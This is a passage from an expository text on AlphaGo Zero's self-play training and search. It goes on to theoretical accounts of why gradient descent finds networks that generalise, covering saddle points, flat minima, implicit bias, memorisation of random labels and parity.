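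Suppose that after 100 simulations A has had 60 visits and averages 0.10, B has had 8 and averages 0.25, and C has had 32 and averages −0.05. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, the totals are about 0.20 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.04 for C. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network gave it the lowest probability. If the search finds a strong reply to B, B's average will drop and the search will go back to A. If B continues to do well, it will get most of the remaining visits. After 1,600 simulations, the counts might be 400 for A, 1,040 for B and 160 for C, which give the search probabilities $\pi = (0.25, 0.65, 0.10)$.

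For the first 30 moves of a game, the program then picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it can explore moves the network rates as unlikely. The program plays both sides until the game ends and is scored under the rules. It then labels each position with a result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

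Every position now comes with two targets, $\pi$ and $z$. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the player in the example wins, it equals $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. A single result is weak evidence about a position, since a player can win from a bad one after an opponent's mistake. Over many similar positions this noise averages out, and $v$ moves towards the average result.

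The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. In the example it is

$$-(0.25 \ln 0.6 + 0.65 \ln 0.1 + 0.10 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.74,$$

and it would fall to about 0.86 if the network matched $\pi$ exactly. The network turns a raw score for each move into a probability, and the slope of this term with respect to a move's raw score is $p - \pi$. That is 0.35 for A, −0.55 for B and 0.20 for C, so a downhill step raises B's score and lowers the other two.

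The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by $c = 0.0001$. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting, where the network fits the training positions closely but not new ones.

In AlphaGo's self-play stage, a defeat made all of the loser's moves less probable, including the good ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the game's result trains only the network's estimate of who will win, and the search provides a separate training target for the choice of move in each position.

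SGD with momentum adjusted the network's parameters, much as it did for AlexNet and ResNet. A separate step, which used no gradients, chose the network that generated the training games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%.

### Three days of training

The first full training run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Gradient descent updated the network 700,000 times, using a batch of 2,048 positions each time. That comes to about 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats.

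Most of the computation went into producing the training examples. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the searches ran the network more than 1.5 trillion times, or about a thousand times for every position used in an update. The proportions are similar for AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes generating games as by far the most computationally demanding part of AlphaZero's training. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts self-play for full-sized Go at roughly 1.5 million hours on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

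AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the match against Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. Both networks learned by SGD with momentum, on nearly the same loss. The main difference was that one network was trained to predict human moves, and the self-taught network was trained to predict the results of search and self-play.

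### How much each part contributed

A second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them, as in ResNet). It lasted 40 days and used 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. They also entered the network without search, playing its most probable move each turn.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
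| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Look-ahead was therefore worth 2,130 points. On the Elo scale, a player who is $D$ points weaker than an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{D/400})$. A deficit of 200 points gives about 24%, and here

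$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx 0.0000047,$$

or about five wins in a million games. Nobody has played a million games to check. The rating programs inferred the gap from games against players of intermediate strength, and it is a long extrapolation to assume that the same curve holds so far out. Over short distances the scale does well. The 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predict a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11, though with more thinking time.

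The 2016 paper gave Fan Hui, the European champion, a rating of 2,908, and the later ratings use the same anchor. Lee Sedol's single win in five games against AlphaGo Lee would put him very roughly at 3,500. By these estimates, the bare network was a little stronger than Fan Hui and clearly weaker than the best players in the world. Reaching this level with a single pass per move was a remarkable result for gradient descent, but it was not superhuman.

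Gradient descent and search depended on each other, so it would be wrong to credit 3,055 points to gradient descent and 2,130 to search. The network learned from the search's choices, so much of its strength came from search during training, and the search would have been close to useless without the network to guide it. Tests of the original AlphaGo show a similar dependence. Silver and colleagues rated its policy network alone at 1,517, and MCTS with quick playouts and simple pattern-matching, but no deep networks, at 1,457. Each part alone played like an amateur, while the complete program on one machine scored 2,890, about 1,400 points higher.

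The design of the network also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games with the same loss, then gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search. Changing from a plain convolutional network to a residual one added over 600 Elo points, though some of that gain may have come from depth rather than the residual network's shortcut connections, since it had 39 layers against 12. Combining the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. The team attributed its gain partly to saved computation, but more to the fact that one set of features had to serve both tasks.

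In *AlphaGo Zero*, an article for DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that all the changes helped but give most of the credit to the new training algorithm. The ratings fit that view if "algorithm" means the whole loop of search, self-play and gradient descent. They don't support crediting gradient descent alone, since AlphaGo had already used it.

### Networks that play without look-ahead

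KataGo, a free Go program that learns in a similar way, shows the same pattern. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that one of KataGo's strongest networks would be rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time. The estimate relies on comparisons with several other programs and could easily be off by a few hundred points. The companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the same network as superhuman with 4,096 simulations per move.

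More is known about chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to play without searching. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which would have taken a single processor 24 years. The network rates every legal move, and the program plays the one rated highest.

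The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. The network also had a little help from Stockfish, which checked its top five moves and picked one when all five seemed more than 99% certain to win. Without this help, the network tended to wander between different ways of winning.

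Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that the evidence doesn't justify calling these networks "grandmaster", and they prefer "master". Online ratings for fast games run well above ratings from in-person tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Even this network owes its strength to search, because its labels came from a program that looks ahead. Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move rated 2,711, about 400 points above the network that learned from it. In the same tournament, Ruoss and colleagues compared the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, with and without MCTS:

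| Network | Most probable move | Move with the best value | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Just 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero's most probable move and 566 to Leela's.

Networks without search have since improved. Monroe and colleagues trained one with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with search. Its design treats each square as a separate unit and adapts to how pieces move. It scored 2,374 when it played its most probable move and 2,466 when it chose the move with the best value, compared with 2,299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues. Playing the most probable move took less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation. The same design added over 100 points to the full Leela program, which uses search.

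The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings are on a scale for chess engines and can't be compared with the figures above. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small, fast network, but its search derives from the minimax programs that failed at Go.

The benefit of extra look-ahead depends on how much look-ahead the program already does. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network by the AlphaZero method for two and a half days on eight graphics cards, then tested it at five levels of look-ahead.

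| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations added more strength than all the others combined. The gains may have flattened partly because the program ran several simulations at once at the two highest levels, which saves time but leaves each simulation with fewer earlier results to use.

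Builders can also choose how to divide the work between training and search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes experiments by Andy Jones on the board game Hex. Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, and a player could make up for less training with more look-ahead, at a predictable rate. Search therefore does not contribute a fixed share of Go skill, and the 2,130 points it added to AlphaGo Zero apply only to one network with five seconds per move.

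### Why the loop works

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play in small steps. At each stage, the network played somewhat better with a 1,600-simulation search than it did alone. Gradient descent only had to make the network imitate that stronger play a little better. The next search then used the improved network and produced better training targets.

In a chess example from Braun, a network rates a move highly because it wins a pawn. The search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply and puts most of its visits into a safer move. Training then makes the network more likely to favour the safer move immediately, when finding it previously took hundreds of simulations. The next search can use those simulations on something else.

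At first the network's judgements are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who has won a finished game. The network learns from those results to estimate who will win, and the search can use even slightly informed estimates to find slightly better moves. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a method that alternates between estimating how well a way of playing does and using the estimates to improve it. In each round the network learned only part of what the search found, but that was enough to make the next search better. After 40 days, the network without search was still 2,130 Elo points behind the program with search.

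The search also tries moves that the network would rarely play. Miłosz and colleagues explain that a network that improves only by playing moves and seeing who wins learns nothing about moves it never plays. Once a move's probability has fallen to almost zero, gradient descent will not raise it again. They tested self-play without search on a version of Leela's network that had already learned from search. With nothing to preserve alternative moves, the network collapsed onto a single opening line. When they penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising, about 2,000 updates raised its score on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. But it still learned no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. In AlphaGo Zero, the bonus for rarely visited moves and the added noise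 make it possible for the search to try such moves and find the good ones.

The strength of the program that generates the training games seems to matter more than its network architecture. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained their networks on self-play games from two programs, one using convolutional networks and the other using their own design. The resulting players were almost equally strong.

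More search per move gives better training targets but fewer of them. Braun points out that a very short search mostly repeats what the network already predicts, while a very long one takes too much compute per example. Braun's run used 300 simulations per move at first and 800 by the end.

The loop can also stall while there is still room to improve. Tsai and colleagues started with a strong 9 by 9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. Another 40 rounds of ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement. They then started many of the self-play games from positions that the program had badly misjudged, instead of from an empty board. After 40 rounds of this, the network won 78.2% of its games.

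## Why does following the local slope find networks that work?

To explain why gradient descent succeeded at image recognition and Go, we need to know why training reaches a low loss instead of getting stuck at a poor local minimum, and why the trained network works on examples it has never seen. Theorists have partial answers to both questions, but the evidence for some of the best-known answers is weaker than their popularity suggests.

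### Saddle points

On the two-valley curve, gradient descent could move only left or right, and it stopped once both ways led uphill. A network with millions of parameters offers millions of directions, so a point with zero slope may curve up along some of them and down along others. Such a point is a saddle. A simple example is the origin of

$$f(x,y) = 5x^2 - y^2,$$

which is the bottom of a valley along $x$ and the top of a hill along $y$. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent halves $x$ and multiplies $y$ by 1.1. A search that starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0.001$ is almost on top of the saddle after ten steps, and then needs about 60 more before $y$ reaches 1. For most of that time the loss hardly changes, and training can look as if it has finished. But the search does get away, which it could not do from a local minimum.

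A popular argument holds that when there are many parameters, almost every point with zero slope is a saddle. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether the loss surface curved up or down in each of $n$ directions. The point would be a local minimum only if the surface curved up in all of them, which has probability $2^{-n}$. That is about one in a million for $n = 20$, and for AlexNet's 60 million parameters it is a number with about 18 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

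*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) made the argument well known. It drew on work by the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean on random functions of many variables. The coin toss is only a rough guide even to those functions, partly because the tosses are not independent. The curvatures of a random function behave like the eigenvalues of a random matrix, which repel one another like electric charges on a line, so they are very unlikely to all be positive. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the chance of all $n$ being positive falls roughly as $e^{-0.275n^2}$. For $n = 20$ that is about $10^{-48}$, far below the one in a million that independent coin tosses would give.

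Bray and Dean found that, in random functions of many variables, the share of directions leading down from a point where the slope is zero depends on the point's height. High up, many directions lead down, and close to the lowest possible value almost none do. This matters more for training than the overall rarity of minima, because if the odds of leading up or down were even at every height, good minima would be as rare as bad ones. If real networks behaved like these random functions, gradient descent could get stuck only at points nearly as good as the global minimum.

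To test this, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images and used Newton's method to look for points with zero slope. As predicted, the points with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) then offered a theoretical reason. They showed that the loss of a simplified network has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. In a large spin glass, nearly all the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum.

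The model drastically simplifies real networks. In a real network, every path that starts from a given pixel carries that pixel's value, but in the model each path has an independent random input. Which paths are active is also random and doesn't depend on the input. The model also assumes that the network has only a small set of distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Baskerville, Keating and colleagues called them "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020).

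The experimental evidence is also in doubt, because the earlier experiments may not have found true saddles. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) tested methods like the one Dauphin's team had used. The methods worked on networks without non-linear units, where algebra gives the right answer for comparison. On an ordinary network, they often stalled at places where the slope was not zero but had stopped changing along its own direction. Plots of loss against downward directions at these places looked strikingly like those from the earlier experiments. The paper also cites a theoretical result that bad local minima exist for almost all networks.

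So bad valleys exist, and nobody has proved that they are rare in the networks people use. The better evidence comes from training, where large networks that start from different random weights usually end up performing about equally well.

### Spare parameters

Large networks also have many more solutions than small ones. The one-parameter network, with input 2 and target 6, had only one, $w = 3$. If we replace $w$ with the product of two parameters, so that the prediction is $abx$, every pair with $ab = 3$ fits the example, including $(1, 3)$, $(1.5, 2)$ and $(30, 0.1)$. These solutions form a curve, and the search may end anywhere on it. The only other point with zero slope is the origin, which is a saddle, so this network has no bad valleys. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer and only linear units have no bad valleys either.

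With non-linear units, extra parameters at least ensure that solutions exist. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a simple ReLU network with $2n + d$ parameters that can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough. The networks the team trained on it had more than a million.

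Separate solutions are often connected by a path of low loss. In the example, the straight line from $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 1)$ passes through $(2, 2)$, where the prediction is 8 and the loss is 4, but a path along the curve $ab = 3$ keeps the loss at zero. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found a similar pattern in real networks. The loss rises on a straight line between two separately trained networks, but a bent path of low loss usually joins them.

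*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) extends this from paths to whole regions. If copies of a partly trained network finish training separately, the average of their parameters can perform better than the copies do. In one small image network, more than 300 such copies still showed no sign of running out of new directions to spread into. Yunis reports that the usual theoretical explanations do not account for this. The connections suggest that training ends in broad, linked regions more than in isolated pits. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the landscape, because every path connects places that training had already found.

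For extremely wide networks, there are proofs that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero or close to it. A layer with a million units shows why width helps. Under the usual scaling, each unit contributes about a thousandth of its value to the output. If every unit changes by a thousandth, each contribution changes by a millionth, and a million of these can add up to a change of 1. The network can therefore learn while its parameters $\theta$ barely move from their starting values $\theta_0$. Over such short distances it is nearly the same as its straight-line approximation,

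$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, so its squared loss is a single bowl with no false valleys.

These proofs require a width that grows quickly with the number of examples, starting weights of a particular size, small steps, and training examples that are not too alike. Real networks are much narrower, and their parameters change a lot during training. In the very wide limit, for example, AlexNet's first filters would have stayed almost random instead of becoming edge detectors. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, illustrate the difference by training a network with 200 hidden units to copy one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly changed, but with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights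 grew and lined up with those of the three units. The proofs describe the first kind of training, called "lazy", while useful networks mostly rely on the second, which tends to need fewer examples.

### The edge of stability

Most convergence proofs assume that the steps are small enough for the loss to fall every time. In a bowl with curvature $c$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta c$, so gradient descent converges only if $\eta$ is below $2/c$. The one-parameter network had a curvature of 8, so its limit was 0.25, which is why a step size of 0.1 worked and 0.3 did not.

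In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, and tracked the curvature in the steepest direction. It rose to the limit of $2/\eta$ and then stayed there or slightly above, whatever step size they chose. They called this regime the edge of stability. In a simple bowl with curvature above $2/\eta$, the search would swing ever more widely from side to side, but these networks continued to improve.

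The two-parameter network shows how that can happen. At a solution, the curvature across the valley is $8(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 80 at $(3, 1)$. With a step size of 0.03, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below about 67. Starting nearby, at $(3.05, 1)$, it jumps back and forth across the valley, and the loss climbs from 0.01 to nearly 15 in eleven steps. But the jumps also move the parameters along the valley to a wider part, where the swings die down. The search settles near $(2.3, 1.3)$, where the curvature is about 57.

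Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that something similar happens in real networks. Swings in the steepest direction push the parameters towards places where the loss is less steep. The step size therefore affects both how fast training proceeds and which solutions it can reach. With a step size of 0.03, gradient descent could never have stayed at $(3, 1)$, even though the loss there is zero.

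### Networks that memorise noise

A network can reach a low training loss and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. They kept everything else the same, including the step sizes. The networks learned nearly all the random labels, and training took only a little longer than usual. The table shows their accuracy on new images when trained without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

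| Network | Trained on true labels | Trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small version of AlexNet | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 10.6% |

Every network in the table got more than 99% of its training labels right. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to new images, so networks trained on them did no better on new images than guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels. Networks could also fit images made of noise.

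The older explanation of generalisation was that if a class of models is too simple to fit random labels, a good fit to real ones is unlikely to be luck. Zhang's networks could fit random labels, so a perfect score on the training images was no evidence that they would do well on others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that even the "effective" model class of such networks, meaning the class that training can actually reach, is not simple.

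Techniques that discourage memorising account for little of Inception's accuracy on new images. It scored 89.1% with augmentation and a penalty on large weights, and about three points lower without them.

The experiment also separates the two puzzles. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero with or without meaningful labels, so a proof that it does so may reveal nothing about performance on new cases. The network and training method were the same in both columns of the table, so the success of the true-label networks must depend partly on the data.

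### A preference for small solutions

When many solutions fit the data equally well, the training method affects which one it finds. For example, a linear model with two weights, trained on one example with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5, fits whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, so $(5, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ both work. The gradient is always a multiple of the input vector $(1, 2)$, so a search that starts from $(0, 0)$ can move only along the line through $(1, 2)$. It stops at $(1, 2)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This preference for small weights comes from starting at zero and following the slope, not from the training objective, and researchers call it an implicit bias.

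Lavie and colleagues show how this bias can help when a model has more parameters than examples. They fit a smooth curve to noisy points with a sum of polynomials, scaled so that wigglier ones needed larger coefficients. Gradient descent therefore fit as much of the data as it could with the smooth polynomials and used the wiggly ones sparingly, to pass exactly through the noisy points. As they added polynomials, the error on new points fell, rose to a peak when there were just enough polynomials to fit every point, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent.

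Here the bias came partly from the training method and partly from the choice and scaling of the polynomials. With the opposite scaling, gradient descent would have favoured wiggly curves. For deep networks the evidence is less exact. Networks without non-linear units provably learn the largest patterns in the data first, given suitable initial weights, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

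### Flat minima

Another theory is that SGD tends to end up in wide, flat valleys and that these generalise better. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima should work well on new data. The intuition is that the loss on new examples has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly. In a valley with curvature $c$, a shift of $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\delta^2$. If the curvature is 50, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the loss. If the curvature is 7,200, the same shift adds 36. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches, which makes the gradient less noisy, led to sharper minima and worse results on new data.

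Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness cannot support this argument. In the two-parameter network, the curvature is 50 at $(1.5, 2)$ and 7,200 at $(30, 0.1)$, yet both settings multiply every input by 3, so they give identical predictions on all data. Similarly, in a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a layer by 20 and dividing the weights out of it by 20 leaves the outputs unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. If flatness is instead measured by the size of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat.

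One reply is to measure flatness differently. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) accepts the point about rescaling, but reports that measures that account for it still correlate well with generalisation. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure that rescaling cannot alter. Training is also more likely to reach some equivalent settings than others. Gradient descent could settle at $(30, 0.1)$ only with a step size below 0.0003, so in practice it would rarely end there. This explains why training avoids some sharp settings, but not why avoiding them should improve predictions, since a nearby flat setting may compute the same function.

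More recent evidence supports the claim that SGD favours flat regions. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that the noise from small batches is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, which helps the search escape narrow valleys. When the loss was cross-entropy, the noise in the layers they studied grew faster than in direct proportion to the curvature, whereas earlier theories had assumed the two were proportional.

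Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, proved a stronger result for a modified form of SGD that adds noise with occasional very large values and caps the length of every step. One capped jump may be enough to leave a narrow valley, while leaving a wide one may take two in quick succession, which happens much less often. For one typical kind of noise and a step size of 0.01, escape takes on the order of 10,000 steps from the narrow valley and a million from the wide one. As the step size shrinks, the search spends almost all its time in the widest valleys. In their experiments, the method also did better than ordinary SGD on new data. The proof does not cover every kind of training, because with milder noise the theory predicts that SGD would stay in its first valley for an extremely long time.

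The link between flatness and good predictions is less certain. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on artificial tasks both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly, depending on the shape of the boundary between the classes. Flatness may help compare similar networks on the same task, but it is not a general explanation of why networks work.

### A preference built into the network

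Architecture also matters. In Zhang's experiment, Inception and the plain network with three hidden layers had about the same number of parameters, were trained with SGD, and fitted the training images perfectly. Inception then classified 86% of new images correctly, compared with 52% for the plain network. SGD's preference for some solutions over others cannot explain that gap unless it works very differently in the two networks. Inception is convolutional, so suitable assumptions about images are built into its design.

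A more general argument says that most of the settings that fit the data are good ones, so that even a blind choice among them would do. It is easiest to follow when each weight can take only $q$ values, a case that Gon Buzaglo and colleagues analysed in 2024. Suppose that a small part of a large network is enough to do the task. Then perhaps $k$ weights need particular values, including the zeros that keep unused units from interfering, and all the others are free. The good settings make up at least $q^{-k}$ of the total. Now call a setting bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. It has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, or roughly $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, of fitting $n$ random examples by luck. The good settings therefore outnumber the lucky bad ones once

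$$n > \frac{k \ln q}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, $q = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 46,000 examples are enough. The formula does not depend on the number of free weights.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to deep ReLU networks whose weights vary continuously. If a network with $w$ units per layer and $d$ layers explains the data, then a random choice among the fitting settings of a larger network, with $W$ units and $D$ layers, has an error of at most about

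$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a small network of 5 units by 2 layers inside a large one of 100 by 10, the top line is 10,000, although the large network has more than 90,000 parameters. The result survives some wrong labels, even if an adversary picks them.

This removes one reason for thinking that gradient descent must be unusually good at finding good solutions. It also fits the random-label experiment, because no small network can fit 50,000 random labels, so the guarantee is not useful in that case. But the random choice is a thought experiment, since nobody can sample at random from all the settings of a large network that fit the data. The proof also doesn't show that the settings SGD finds resemble randomly chosen ones. Experiments that train networks by guesswork test this more directly.

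### Structure in the data

No preference, whether it comes from SGD or from the architecture, helps with every possible task. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the training set covers three of the inputs. Two labelings fit the training set, and they differ only on the fourth input. If all labelings are equally likely, no method can predict the fourth label better than chance. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem.

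Real data has structure. In photographs, edges make up parts, and parts make up objects. Simon and colleagues suggest that such shared patterns partly explain why one training method works on so many kinds of data. Transformers build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, but Simon and colleagues note that the two perform about equally well on vision tasks when they have the same data, computation and training recipe. So the gap between Inception and the plain network isn't proof that only one architecture suits images.

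The three explanations can each be partly right. A bias towards simple functions, from either source, is useful because many of the functions people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.

### Parity, where the slope says nothing

Some easy tasks, such as parity, give gradient descent no useful slope to follow. In parity, someone secretly picks some positions in a string of bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks on this task and found that they did no better than guessing once the strings were about 30 bits long.

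With two bits and both positions chosen, the label is "even" for 00 and 11 and "odd" for 01 and 10. Knowing only the first bit doesn't help predict the label, because each value goes with "even" half the time. With more positions, knowing all but one of the chosen bits still leaves "even" and "odd" equally likely. A network that has found most of the chosen positions does no better than one that has found none, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

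The effect on the slope is easy to calculate. Write the labels as $y = \pm 1$, and let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output for input $x$ changes as one of its parameters increases. With squared loss, the only part of that parameter's slope that depends on the secret positions is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. There are $2^n$ possible choices of positions, and their label functions are all uncorrelated with one another. The squares of the averages $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ over all the choices must therefore add up to $\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$, so that

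$$\text{average of } \big(\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]\big)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

For 30 bits, the useful part of the slope is typically about $1/32{,}768$ of the size of $g$. Detecting it above the sampling noise would take roughly a billion examples. The rest of the slope doesn't depend on the secret, so gradient descent takes nearly the same path for almost every choice of positions.

The task is not hard in other ways. A modest ReLU network can compute the answer, and 40 random examples almost always contain enough information to identify the positions. Ordinary algebra finds them quickly by treating each example as an equation. Taking better steps from the same slope would not help much, because the slope contains almost no information about the positions.

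Parity is easier to learn when the secret involves few bits. There are only 435 ways to choose two positions out of 30, so the same calculation allows a much stronger signal. Images are easier still, because partial knowledge helps. A network that can detect only patches of colour has a better than even chance of telling a frog from a ship, and it can improve from there. Some games have rules closer to parity, such as Nim, in which players take objects from heaps.

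### What theory has settled by 2026

The clearest progress concerns the path that training takes. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that full-batch gradient descent on realistic networks makes small oscillations around a smooth path that goes downhill while avoiding high curvature. The step size determines how strongly the path avoids high curvature. Simon and colleagues consider the step size mathematically understood in full-batch training, but say the theory does not yet fully extend to SGD or to methods such as Adam.

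Madhow and Wang proved that a network can do well on new cases without any help from the optimiser if a much smaller network could explain the data. It is unknown whether this condition holds for photographs or Go positions with numbers small enough to make the bound useful.

Simon and colleagues list several basic questions as open. Many researchers believe that deep networks favour simple functions, but nobody has found a definition of "simple" that works outside special cases. Theorists cannot yet explain why curvature rises during training, or why keeping it low only sometimes improves predictions. They also lack a good mathematical description of the structure in natural data, and they do not know why Adam and Muon consistently train large language models better than plain SGD does.

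## What changes when a weaker or stronger method trains the same network?

Theory has not settled how much of a network's success comes from gradient descent and how much from the space of weights that it searches. Researchers can investigate this by training the same network with a different method. If random guessing finds networks that generalise just as well, then it matters little which of the possible solutions gradient descent picks. If a method that reaches a lower loss finds better networks, then the crudeness of gradient descent has made networks worse than they could have been.

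### Guessing until something fits

The crudest method sets every weight at random, checks whether the network labels all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it does not. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this guess-and-check. It is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network chose between two labels for each of $n$ images as if by coin toss, getting them all right would take about $2^n$ guesses, which is 65,536 for 16 images and about a trillion for 40. Chiang and colleagues found that, with so few training images, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD. Pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help, did about as well without computing any slopes.

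*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces this result to the design of the network. Most random settings of an ordinary ReLU network compute simple functions, so a random setting that happens to fit the data is probably simple too. Guess-and-check still worked with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with a network designed without this bias towards simple functions. Random guessing rarely finds the settings that fit the training data but fail on new data.

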